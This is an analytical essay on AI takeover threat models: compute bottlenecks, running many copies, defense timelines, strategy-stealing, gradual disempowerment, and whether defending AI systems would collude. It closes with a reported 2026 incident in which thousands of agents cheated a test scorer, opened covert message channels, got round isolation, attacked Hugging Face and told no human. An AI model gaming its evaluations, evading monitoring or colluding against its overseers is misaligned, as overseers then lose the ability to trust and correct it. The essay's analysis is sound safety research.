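Much of the disagreement is about experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips, so a million automated researchers might have far more ideas than they could test. Davidson and Houlden assume that better thinking can partly make up for scarce experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from AI companies to examine this assumption and got opposite answers from two versions of its model. In the baseline version, thinking substitutes well for computing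 power. In a version that accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, it hardly substitutes at all, and an intelligence explosion without more chips would be unlikely. The main question is whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

The tasks that AI cannot yet do could slow progress in the same way. In *Efficiency vs Capability*, better technology lets each chip do more research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. If the tasks are complements and every project has a step that requires a human decision, running a thousand times as many copies of the AI doesn't eliminate the wait. Removing that step may help more than adding the copies.

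*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress is already self-reinforcing. It tracks two feedback loops from better algorithms, which can make further algorithms easier or harder to find and also produce more capable AI that helps with the search. Progress accelerates on its own only if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent. If the search gets harder, so that the rate would rise by only 0.3 percent without AI's help, that help must add more than 0.7 percentage points.

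They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point on Epoch's index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. That is too low, though they think the number is rising. At 9 percent per point, a company 8 points ahead would get about twice as much research productivity from its AI as a company using the best open model, and at 15 percent it would get about three times as much.

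This result is consistent with Davidson and Houlden, who describe what happens after AI has automated the research. But Cunningham and colleagues also show that full automation would not guarantee an explosion, because progress would still slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. They also distinguish narrow from broad ability. AI might get very good at improving its own training while its skill at business or warfare grew much more slowly, in which case an explosion inside the laboratory would give less of an advantage outside it.

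Even progress that isn't self-sustaining can be a problem for defenders. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, automating the research initially makes software progress eight times as fast. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, overall progress would run at about four times its recent rate, with a doubling every 0.9 months. At that speed, an agent with 1 percent of the hardware would need a six-month lead to offset its disadvantage, and it could build up much of that lead before diminishing returns slowed its progress.

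### Many copies of a human-level system

An agent might not need to be more capable than its opponents if it could run enough copies of itself. Karnofsky estimates on Cold Takes that the hardware used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He supposes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used in many months of training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

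The number depends heavily on the assumptions. Davidson and Houlden discuss a company that starts with 30,000 expert-level AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which is equivalent to 900,000 people. That is a few hundred times fewer than in Karnofsky's example, but 900,000 tireless experts who share one goal would still be a serious opponent, and both estimates allow for rapid growth.

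The danger from the copies depends on who else can run similar systems. If other developers are four months behind, other people could soon run human-level systems too, and the first developer's copies would be one population among several. The argument is therefore strongest for the months when only one developer has the system, or if the other populations join the takeover attempt.

Karnofsky also considers a world in which people cautiously run very few AI systems, which he describes, borrowing from the researcher Carl Shulman, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". An agent could rent or break into chips that nobody is using for AI, make a few copies of itself, earn money, buy more computing power and grow, perhaps while looking like an ordinary trading firm. Running few AI systems therefore does not by itself keep an agent small, and it leaves people with fewer systems to defend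 them when the agent appears. They would also have to secure the unused chips.

### Time to build the defenses

Even when no agent is far ahead, defenders need time to turn what their AI systems can do into working protection. Suppose a dangerous agent gets a new ability A months after that ability first appears anywhere. If people need B months to design and test a defense and I months to install it, the time they have to spare is

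A − B − I

AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time" for this reason. Suppose A is seven months, the top of AISI's range, and a hospital group needs two months to design better protection for its network and twelve months to replace its old equipment. The group would finish seven months late. If AI made the design work ten times as fast, the group would still finish more than five months late.

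Installing defenses is slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, a key US meeting about emergency approval of a Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A month's delay lets an attacker's ability grow by about 19 percent if it doubles every four months, or fourfold if it doubles every two weeks.

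Attackers can also use the delay between when defenders publish a fix and when it reaches users' computers. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

Toner calls the period between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments can't keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a government may be able to control who builds it, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. She says a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming chip within a couple of years. A government trying to stop everyone from reaching a fixed level of ability would have to watch more and more people,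 and would still fail.

Toner would use the buffer to make society harder to hurt. Power and water companies could learn what attacks to expect and get help with their security. Software makers could use the best models to find flaws before attackers do, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and build better systems for detecting disease. She says she isn't an expert in these fields and offers the measures as a sketch. Some can be simple, such as stockpiling masks, which work against many diseases, including ones nobody has thought of.

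People can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of dangerous abilities for a limited time, and by forecasting those abilities earlier so that defenders can start work before the first model has them. If the hospital group starts nine months early, it finishes two months before the attacker arrives instead of seven months after. Acting on a wrong forecast would waste money, but that is less serious than the patient deaths that could result from a late one.

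*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail what people could do with the time. It distinguishes avoidance, which makes a harmful use of AI harder or less attractive, from defense, which stops the use from doing its initial damage, and remedy, which limits the consequences. Against an attack on a power grid, avoidance might mean detecting intruders early, defense might mean repairing software flaws, and remedy might mean backup power for hospitals and regular practice at restarting the grid.

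Remedies are especially useful against surprises, since a backup generator helps no matter what caused the blackout, but they are of little use after a completed takeover. Bernardi and colleagues also discuss a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more important decisions to AI because it seems to do better than people. They suggest, as one remedy, that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from powerful positions, much as competition authorities break up harmful business arrangements. This could work only if it happened early, while the agencies still had the power to act.

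They call a society resilient if it can keep repeating a cycle: identify the risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure the results. But this cycle can be slow. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. An adaptation that takes decades does little against an ability that spreads within a year, even if people understand the problem well.

### Would more time be enough?

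Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares are much less hopeful about using extra time this way. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, part of the online companion to their book about superintelligence, they say time matters only if humanity uses it to prevent the creation of a dangerous superintelligence, because they don't expect anyone to stop one afterwards.

They grant that governments could make every DNA laboratory check its orders and could greatly improve internet security. They think this would be the hardest thing humanity has ever done and that it almost certainly wouldn't work. If people closed the laboratories to a superintelligence, it might buy robots and build a secret laboratory, or start a religion and have its followers do the work. They think it would most likely find a way that people hadn't anticipated. They also argue that an AI able to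 secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost certainly be dangerous itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest against a world that prepares with AI much weaker than the attacker's, because the defenders then have to foresee many possible attacks by something far more capable than they are. The argument is weaker if the defenders' systems are only a few months behind and have far more hardware, since those systems could look for secret laboratories and unexpected plans too. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to doubt that people could trust such systems, but they do not show that a superintelligence must beat opponents of nearly equal ability. They are right that current efforts are tiny compared with what the plan needs. Their example is the American telephone network, where known weaknesses still let foreign spies listen to officials' calls.

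Toner says her argument about buffers does not cover takeover by AI, and she is much less confident about adapting to machines more capable than people. People have long experience of criminals and terrorists getting better tools, but none of living with an opponent of this kind. She also doubts that adaptation would succeed if several new threats arrived within a few years.

A buffer exists only if a safe system has the ability before a dangerous one does. Suppose a company's new model is the first to discover how to break into a widely used type of control system, and is also the first with goals of its own. Then A is zero. If the company's rivals are four months behind, their own systems will not be able to find the flaw for another four months. Until then, defenders have only the protection they installed earlier, in response to weaker models or to a forecast.

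Weaker models may give some warning, because an ability often appears in a limited form before it becomes dangerous. They give less warning when progress comes in jumps. AISI reported that two closed models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. Their developers could restrict or withdraw them, so defenders had a chance to respond before the ability spread. Defenders would not have had that chance if the model that made the jump had been the attacker.

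## Whether holding most resources keeps most influence

An unaligned agent that is no more capable than its opponents could still start small and grow until it controlled most of the world. Suppose it begins with 1 percent of the world's resources, such as money, land and computing hardware, while people and the AI systems that work for them hold the other 99 percent. A prepared world stays safe only if people keep most of their influence in the years that follow. A short mathematical argument suggests that they can if they can do whatever the agent does.

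### The symmetry argument

In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* (2017), Jessica Taylor models the contest as a game in which each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize. The shares are non-negative and add up to 1. The game is also symmetric, meaning that a player's share depends on the actions everyone chooses and not on which player it is, so two players who swapped actions would swap shares.

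Taylor proves that if a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, and knows how its opponents choose their actions, it can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize. Suppose one of 100 players is an unaligned AI and the other 99 form a coalition, so k is 100. Each coalition member chooses in the same way as the AI, making a separate random draw if the AI chooses at random. By symmetry, all 100 players expect the same share, so the coalition expects 99 percent. This works even if the coalition knows nothing about the circumstances that decide which actions pay off.

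If the opponents are a group, the majority divides into groups of the same size. This also helps against spies, because each group acts separately and has to keep its secrets among only as many members as the opponents have. Without the division, the smaller side could probably spy on the larger one more easily than the reverse.

How much a majority can get depends on the game. In one of Taylor's examples, each player picks a number, say from 1 to 1,000, and those who pick the most popular number divide the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number can expect at least 99.9 percent of it. A commenter pointed out that in other games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can't get more than half. A minority has no general guarantee, so people would lose this protection if their share fell below half.

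Real contests are less symmetric. If an agent gets rich by buying the mine next to its factory, others can't buy that mine. They would have to copy a more general method, such as looking for undervalued mines, and Taylor sees no obvious way to infer that method from the agent's actions.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano applies Taylor's argument to a world where people hold 99 percent of the resources and an unaligned AI holds 1 percent. People could form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. His strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a comparable strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. If so, people should end up with about 99 percent of the influence.

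Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it. An AI that wants only paperclips can turn a steelworks into a paperclip factory today. People don't yet know what they want in the long run, so they need resources they can put to many uses, such as money, energy and machines. Christiano assumes they can gather these as effectively as the AI gathers what it needs.

The name comes from game theory and doesn't involve stealing. People's AI systems would find good strategies the same way the unaligned AI does, so they wouldn't always have to act after it. But this doesn't help against every strategy. Suppose the unaligned AI hides and prepares a single attack that would kill everyone else. The 99 groups could have designed the same attack, but they can't aim it at an opponent they don't know about, and they wouldn't be willing to kill everyone.

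Christiano treats the assumption as a useful approximation, though he doesn't think it is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail, which the table groups by cause.

| Cause | How copying fails | How serious Christiano thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems and institutions don't serve people | People can build capable AI but not aligned AI | The most important failure |
| | Institutions pursue aims of their own | A real problem, but less worrying than AI alignment |
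| People are vulnerable | People are easier to kill than software | A big liability, though extreme protection will almost certainly be unnecessary |
| | An attacker manipulates people into wanting something else | Possibly worse, because avoiding other people is so costly |
| | Some values are easier to spread by persuasion | More important than physical fragility, because it matters before AI is powerful |
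| | Values change between generations | Not something he worries about much |
| Some agents will do what others won't | They make threats when bargaining | No firm view, but it could be a big deal |
| | They take reckless risks | Probably not a big deal |
| AI systems use their resources more effectively | They coordinate better than people do | Probably not a big problem |
| | People spend on things other than the future | Probably small, but he isn't confident |
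| The future is stranger than expected | Influence over simulated worlds matters | He rarely thinks about it |

The first failure in the table is the most troublesome for a world that hopes to manage without solving alignment. If every capable AI wanted paperclips, building one would serve people who also wanted paperclips but would be a terrible strategy for everyone else. Drexler's AI services might avoid this problem because they do limited tasks and need no goals of their own. But the symmetry argument would apply only if people using those services were about as good as the unaligned agent at gaining and protecting influence.

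The vulnerability of human bodies gives the agent another advantage. It could threaten to release an engineered plague, which would not infect software, or to ruin the ecosystems that people live on. Christiano notes that people may also have an advantage, since machines depend on a lot of complicated infrastructure. An agent that destroyed the power grid would need another way to power its own computers.

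An attacker may be able to win by persuasion, without killing anyone. If a defense system does whatever its director wants, an attacker can defeat it by changing what she wants. Christiano thinks people could protect themselves by talking to others only under very controlled conditions, but many wouldn't accept such a life. Persuasion can also favor some values over others. If people are much easier to convert to a simple ideology than to a complicated one, only those who hold the simple ideology can gain influence through mass persuasion.

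The agent with 1 percent of resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The other 99 groups can't make the same threat, because carrying it out would destroy everything they care about. The threat depends on the agent's ability to carry it out, so defenses that prevented the destruction would also weaken the agent's bargaining position. Reckless agents have a similar advantage, because they can use productive but dangerous technologies that cautious groups avoid. Christiano worries less about reckless agents, because he thinks someone who tries to kill everyone is more likely to do it than someone who only risks it.

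Finally, AI systems may find it easier to work together, especially if they can state their goals precisely and agree on a compromise. But even if a coalition with 1 percent of the resources used them three times as effectively as anyone else, it would have only as much influence as a coalition with about 3 percent.

### Spending and growth

People want holidays and hospitals as well as influence over the future. Suppose the agent invests everything it has and people invest a tenth of what they have. The agent invests 1 unit and people invest 9.9, so the agent's share of all investment is

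1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%

Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage. That is right if people then reinvest everything they earn on their 9.9 units. If they keep spending part of their earnings, the agent gains on them every year. Suppose that anyone who reinvests everything can double their resources in a year, but people spend half of each year's gain. The agent's resources then grow by 100 percent a year and people's by 50 percent. They are equal when

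0.01 × 2^t = 0.99 × 1.5^t

which gives t = ln 99 / ln(4/3), or about 16 years. The agent has 9 percent after eight years, half after 16 and about 76 percent after 20. These growth rates are far above those of any economy today. If the agent grew by 10 percent a year and people by 5 percent, it would take about 99 years to catch up.

The agent could become dangerous long before then. If defense takes twelve times as many resources as attack, as in the earlier example, people can hold off an agent with 1 percent of the world's resources but not one with 9 percent.

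But a majority can also stop a minority from doing harm instead of copying it, as Christiano points out. The symmetry argument leaves this out. If people learn that the agent is preparing a plague, they can close its laboratory. If it is growing too fast, they can tax it. In the example with yearly doubling, a tax of half the agent's gains would reduce its growth to 50 percent, and its share would stay at 1 percent. This is much closer to how a prepared world would defend itself. It works only if people know about the agent, agree on what to do, and act while they are still strong enough, so an agent with 1 percent has a good reason to hide.

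### Can an AI that defers to people keep up?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, thinks that strategy-stealing conflicts with Christiano's approach to safety. Christiano wants AI systems to follow their users' short-term preferences, including the preference to stay in control. An unaligned agent doesn't have to wait for a user and can plan for the distant future with superhuman skill. If a user doesn't realize that some technology will be valuable in twenty years, an AI that defers to her may not develop it.

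Dai compares her situation to playing chess against a superhuman program. You can see your opponent getting better positions, but you can't do the same unless you let your own program choose all your moves.

Christiano replies that a short-term preference could be to make money and remain in control of it, or to gain influence that the user can direct later, rather than a narrow instruction such as starting a car company. The AI would interpret this preference as the user would after careful thought. If she and the AI both understand that other agents are collecting more useful resources, then she wants to collect them too. Dai answers that she might understand this and still have no way to match those agents while staying in control. They did not reach agreement.

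Dai's objection is strongest when success depends on long plans that people can't check. It is weaker for some kinds of defense, because an engineer can see whether an interceptor hit its target without understanding every step of the interceptor's design.

### Losing influence without an attack

So far, this report has considered an agent that tries to gain power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system tried to take it from them.

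People influence the economy and the state through deliberate choices, such as what to buy and whom to vote for. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human work may be a more important source of influence. In the United States, pay for labor has been about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. Companies need workers who can do their jobs, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers who will cooperate. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, those needs disappear. A company that insists on human managers may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

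A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments that rely on oil revenue. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with machines would remove that restraint. Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers used to weaken along with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

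Solving the problem in one place can make it worse in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on the government for income at a time when it no longer needs them.

People might not notice the loss at first. If their income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, they would be richer, but their share of total income would fall from 100 percent to 2 percent. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues don't think aligning each AI system with its developer's wishes would prevent this, because each system could do its job well while the economy as a whole stopped serving people.

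Tom Davidson, who helped produce the estimates of a software intelligence explosion, disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that wages would disappear, but asks why AI systems would own anything. If they don't, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied workers might keep those wages low, and governments could tax them. He expects wealth and power to end up with a few people. He thinks that everyone losing power after alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

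Kulveit answered that owning something and controlling it are different. Investors can't easily tell which assets will keep their value while the whole economy is changing, and their property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. He pointed out that Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how it is spent. Another commenter objected that the way British kings lost their power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, since Parliament's supporters fought Charles I and beheaded him.

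Davidson gives a good reason to doubt that AI systems would end up with everything just because people stopped working. But he thinks it more likely that a few hundred people would own nearly all the world's AI. Almost everyone would then have lost their influence, even though humanity would still hold 99 percent of the resources in the sense Christiano's argument uses.

Davidson also tried to make the most convincing version of the case he was criticizing. In it, competing companies sell AI systems that flatter their users and quietly use most resources for their own purposes, and people adopt beliefs that justify allowing this. Those who want the truth could use honest AI to protect their own wealth, but they might own less than 1 percent of the total. If the rest of the public voted on how to use the world's resources, this minority couldn't copy that strategy, because it would be outvoted.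 Davidson found the story coherent but unlikely.

### Would people fight back?

A gradual process gives people time to object. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. In his view, these scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow it. People form movements, governments respond, and a technology's path changes as a result. He also thinks that the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause social upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumor can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers believe it.

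Davidson likewise expects people to understand the danger better as it develops, and to have AI help in dealing with it. Kulveit and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make them richer still.

Who is right probably depends on timing. A general strike can force a government to negotiate while the economy still runs on human work, but it would achieve nothing if machines did all the work. Jedlička is therefore persuasive about the early years, but resistance that began only after most people were no longer economically necessary would have much less leverage.

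### Values that compete badly

The symmetry argument also assumes that an agent's values don't affect how well it competes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this assumption in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025). He separates labor from the values that direct it. For example, when parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard's labor serves the parents' values. Carlsmith thinks that humans will eventually be uncompetitive at almost every kind of labor, but that human values could still do well if capable AI systems served those values.

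Some contests, such as arms races, leave everyone worse off. Carlsmith is hopeful that better technology will help people agree to avoid such waste. He is more worried about agents with whom no agreement is possible, such as a "locust" that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as it can. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Even an agent that wanted to make paperclips would think this wasteful, because it would want the material, but on a journey of 100 million years the locust would arrive about a million years earlier.

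People could also lose influence for more ordinary reasons. They may refuse to lie or steal, or may stop to consider whether a plan is right while a competitor carries it out. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require people to restrict some competition, at least from agents like locusts. He finds this frightening, because the power to decide which agents may exist could produce a tyranny or stop all further progress.

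How much restriction people need depends partly on whether they can defend what they already have. One reader of the talk gave about an 80 percent chance that defense has the advantage in space, and guessed that leaving locusts alone would reduce the future's value by about 20 percent on average. Carlsmith, who says he is no expert on the physics, was surprised at how confident people are about such questions.

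### What defenses against attack leave open

Most of the defenses in Drexler's plan would do nothing about gradual disempowerment. They guard against physical attacks, but people can also lose influence through legal decisions that may benefit those who make them. For example, a company might replace its last human manager, or an investment fund might let AI choose its purchases and buy farmland at the market price. Automated defenses could even speed the process up, since a state that no longer needs human soldiers has one less reason to keep the public on its side.

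Other measures would have to deal with this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of GDP goes to AI and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, so that people can see their influence shrinking. They also want to limit how much influence AI systems can accumulate. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, says he knows of no good solution and that all the known options seem horrible.

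Davidson proposes that governments tax AI and use the money to give everyone some capital, which they would have to invest and could spend only the returns from. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year. They would still need courts willing to protect their property from richer and more capable owners.

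## Whether the defending AI systems would stay on the human side

When people compare the two sides' hardware and resources, they count the defending AI systems as being on the human side. But if alignment has failed, those systems may have goals of their own. Suppose twenty AI systems guard a country's power grid, and an unaligned agent offers each a share of whatever it gains in return for access. If all twenty accept, none of them is left defending the grid, however widely people had distributed the AI.

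The defending AI systems could collude with the agent, meaning they would cooperate with it toward a shared end against the interests of the people they work for. This could suddenly change the balance of power. If systems running on 49 percent of the world's AI hardware joined an agent that had 1 percent, together they could match everyone else without any technical lead.

### What a plot needs

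Drexler answers this objection in section 20 of his 2019 report. He expanded the argument in 2022 and restated it, with comments from 2025, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He thinks that whether AI systems collude depends on their circumstances, which the people who build and connect them can choose.

| What helps systems collude | What hinders them | How people could arrange it |
|---|---|---|
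| Only a few need to join | Many need to join | Have many systems propose and check plans |
| The plot survives some refusals | One refusal ruins it | Let any single critic raise the alarm |
| They have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict | Build different systems and set some to find fault with others |
| Any system can contact any other | Information flows through a few narrow channels | Connect only the systems whose work requires it |
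| They deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others did | They make single decisions that others mostly can't see | Use fixed models that keep no memory between problems |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about one another's situation | Give each system only the information its task needs |

For the power grid, some AI systems could guard the controls while others, from different developers, looked for signs that a guard had given an intruder access. The two groups would have no direct way to communicate. Starting each system afresh with every problem would also keep it from building trust with other systems or punishing traitors, as conspirators who deal with each other repeatedly can.

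Drexler argues that people would want most of these arrangements anyway, since competing proposals and hostile reviewers also produce better answers. To refute the claim that superintelligent systems would always collude, he only needs to show that some workable arrangement prevents collusion, and he does not show that companies will choose it.

He also considers systems so capable that they infer one another's existence and decide to cooperate without communicating. He replies that, by the same reasoning, they would infer that some of the other systems are unlike them and have the job of catching them.

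Drexler wrote his conditions for systems that answer questions, where people control the input and can wipe the memory afterwards. An agent that patrols a network for a week has to remember what it saw and communicate with other agents, so it can't meet all of the conditions.

### How secrecy depends on independence

Suppose each AI system in a plot has a 95 percent chance of keeping it secret, and a single report to people is enough to end the plot. If n systems decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.95ⁿ. But whatever leads one copy of a model to keep quiet will probably lead the other copies to keep quiet too. If copies always decide alike, n should be the number of different models rather than the number of systems.

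| Systems in the plot | All independent | Copies of five models | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 77% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 77% | 95% |

Different models can also share a reason to collude, perhaps because their developers trained them in similar ways. Let s be the chance that they share a reason strong enough to keep all of them quiet. The secret then holds with probability

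s + (1 − s) × 0.95ⁿ

If s is 20 percent, adding more systems never brings the chance below 20 percent.

The calculation also depends on one report being enough to stop the plot. If the grid plot needs only fifteen of the twenty systems, and those that refuse say nothing, the chance of finding enough members is above 99.9 percent. One critic of Drexler pointed out that dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small, because in a larger circle a rebel can more easily gather enough support for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder. He was describing plots that fail if anyone reports them, while the critic was describing coups that can succeed without everyone's support.

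### Could smarter systems cooperate anyway?

Yudkowsky gave the standard objection in a public exchange with Drexler in 2022. If twenty systems are much smarter than people and can all do better by cooperating, he thinks it is arrogant to expect that people could set them against one another. Each system could predict the others' reasoning and cooperate only if the others were likely to cooperate too. People couldn't take part in this cooperation because they can't predict the systems well enough.

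The defending AIs could collude against humans even if their goals differed. In an illustration that Yudkowsky endorsed, two AIs would both rather kill everyone and flip a coin for the universe than give people time to switch them off. If each AI values winning the universe at 1 and anything else at 0, the coin flip is worth 0.5 to each, which is better than being switched off. Their reason to collude disappears only if their goals are almost exactly opposed. If each valued the other's victory at −1, the coin flip would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, no better than being switched off. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build AIs with goals that exactly opposed using today's training methods.

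Another participant thought this left out what happens after the coin flip. Two agents that want to rebuild the universe in different ways are rivals, and each must expect the stronger to eventually turn on the weaker. Either might do just as well by siding with people. If a few AI systems were even partly aligned with people, they could become the core of a coalition that others joined. But agents may be able to make promises they cannot break. For instance, two of them could jointly design a third whose main purpose was to enforce their treaty.

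How much the danger of betrayal deters a system depends on its goals. In the grid example, a system that joins the plot has about a 38 percent chance that the other nineteen all keep quiet. A system whose only job is to inspect transformers would gain nothing from a twentieth of the universe, so it has no reason to take the risk. An agent with unlimited ambitions might value that share a million times more than continuing in its job, and would then accept even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. Drexler's arrangements therefore protect people much better when most of the defenders are limited services, but the market has been moving toward agents.

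Yudkowsky granted that people might keep fairly weak AI systems from cooperating, but asked what those systems could do to stop much stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler agreed that this was the key question and answered with his plan for building defenses in advance. Yudkowsky also thought that setting AIs to spy on each other was more dangerous than building one that thought only about a single technology, because spies have to think about minds and deception. He and Drexler did not reach agreement.

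A more practical critic worried that copies of an AI system might cooperate because each recognizes itself in the others. He also doubted that anyone could stop models from communicating once companies had put them on the internet, and noted that language models learn from much of the same text. Drexler answered that people should treat any number of copies as one source of information, and that each of these objections showed only that one of his six conditions might fail in some cases. The critic found the second point unhelpful, since people have to choose between approaches by how likely they are to work.

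One reader found it plausible that careful design and a large, varied group of systems could make collusion very unlikely. But he expected collusion between only two systems with no constraints on them to become nearly certain as they grew more capable.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The 2022 exchange had little evidence to draw on. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, intending each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did. Two of the investigators work at the research nonprofit METR and the third at Redwood Research, and they spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

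Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed signs of other agents and found a way to leave them messages. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined in. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part in the attack.

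The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could make it accept false solutions. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other agents. These labels, which the investigators did not have time to check carefully, suggest that most agents joined because they expected to benefit.

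Some agents with little of their computing budget left nevertheless volunteered for experiments that would help the group but probably make them fail their own tasks, and others pressured reluctant agents. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who found this focus on collective effort one of the report's most striking findings and pointed to the agents' "rational sacrifice" for the greater good.

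The group also invented ways to organize itself. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and many agents who received them passed work on to others. Agents announced plans and waited for vetoes. After one accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 began to publish cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. Within five days, these agents were building tools for trust, which conspirators are supposed to find hard to establish. But agents sometimes ignored one another's requests to wait, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

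Many agents recognized that the attack lay outside their task, and some doubted that it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." There were exceptions. One agent declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. The agent that had proposed the plan obeyed the veto.

None of the agents told a human. A search of the records found between three and six that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to report but didn't look for one. This matters for Drexler's second condition because a single critic can ruin a plot only if it has someone to tell and thinks it should tell them.

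If 1,200 independent agents had each had a 0.25 percent chance of alerting someone, the chance that all of them stayed silent would have been only 5 percent. But about 95 percent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, so their silence is close to a single observation of how that model behaves in one unusual situation. It is much weaker evidence of what 1,200 different systems would do.

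### How far the incident tests Drexler's conditions

Nearly everything favored collusion. The agents were mostly copies, had similar problems, and could see what the others had done. The group could also manage without those that refused. OpenAI had relied on isolation, which is one of Drexler's conditions, and the agents got around it. The incident is therefore good evidence that isolation can fail when it is the main protection, but it barely tests his claims about varied systems with opposed jobs.

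The agents were also trying to pass a test, a smaller aim than that of the plotters in Yudkowsky's argument, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they meant to deceive people. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments so readily. If so, different training might prevent much of this behavior, but the investigators did not examine that question.

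Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, was nonetheless alarmed. According to Mother Jones, she wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how quickly things are changing. The incident supports her judgment in one respect, because few people had expected hundreds of agents to organize themselves without being asked, but it does not show that the agents would have cooperated to seize power.

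It was not an isolated event. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* describes OpenAI's finding that agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May. The company closed that channel in early July, and agents soon found another. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on an old German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. They were working on timed research tasks and were supposed to be able only to read the internet, but they used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. The investigators believe this group was distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face, though they could see only the posts, not the agents' private reasoning.

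### Would agents from different developers join?

All the agents in the July attack seem to have come from OpenAI. About 5 percent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, so different models did cooperate. But two models from the same company may share training data, methods and habits, including working with other agents. This case doesn't show whether a model from Anthropic or Google would have joined the group, ignored it or reported it.

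GLM-5.2, a model from a different developer, helped Hugging Face defend itself, so at least one outside system worked against the group. This is weak evidence that defending systems would stay on the human side, because analyzing an attack for its victim is very different from being invited to join the attackers.

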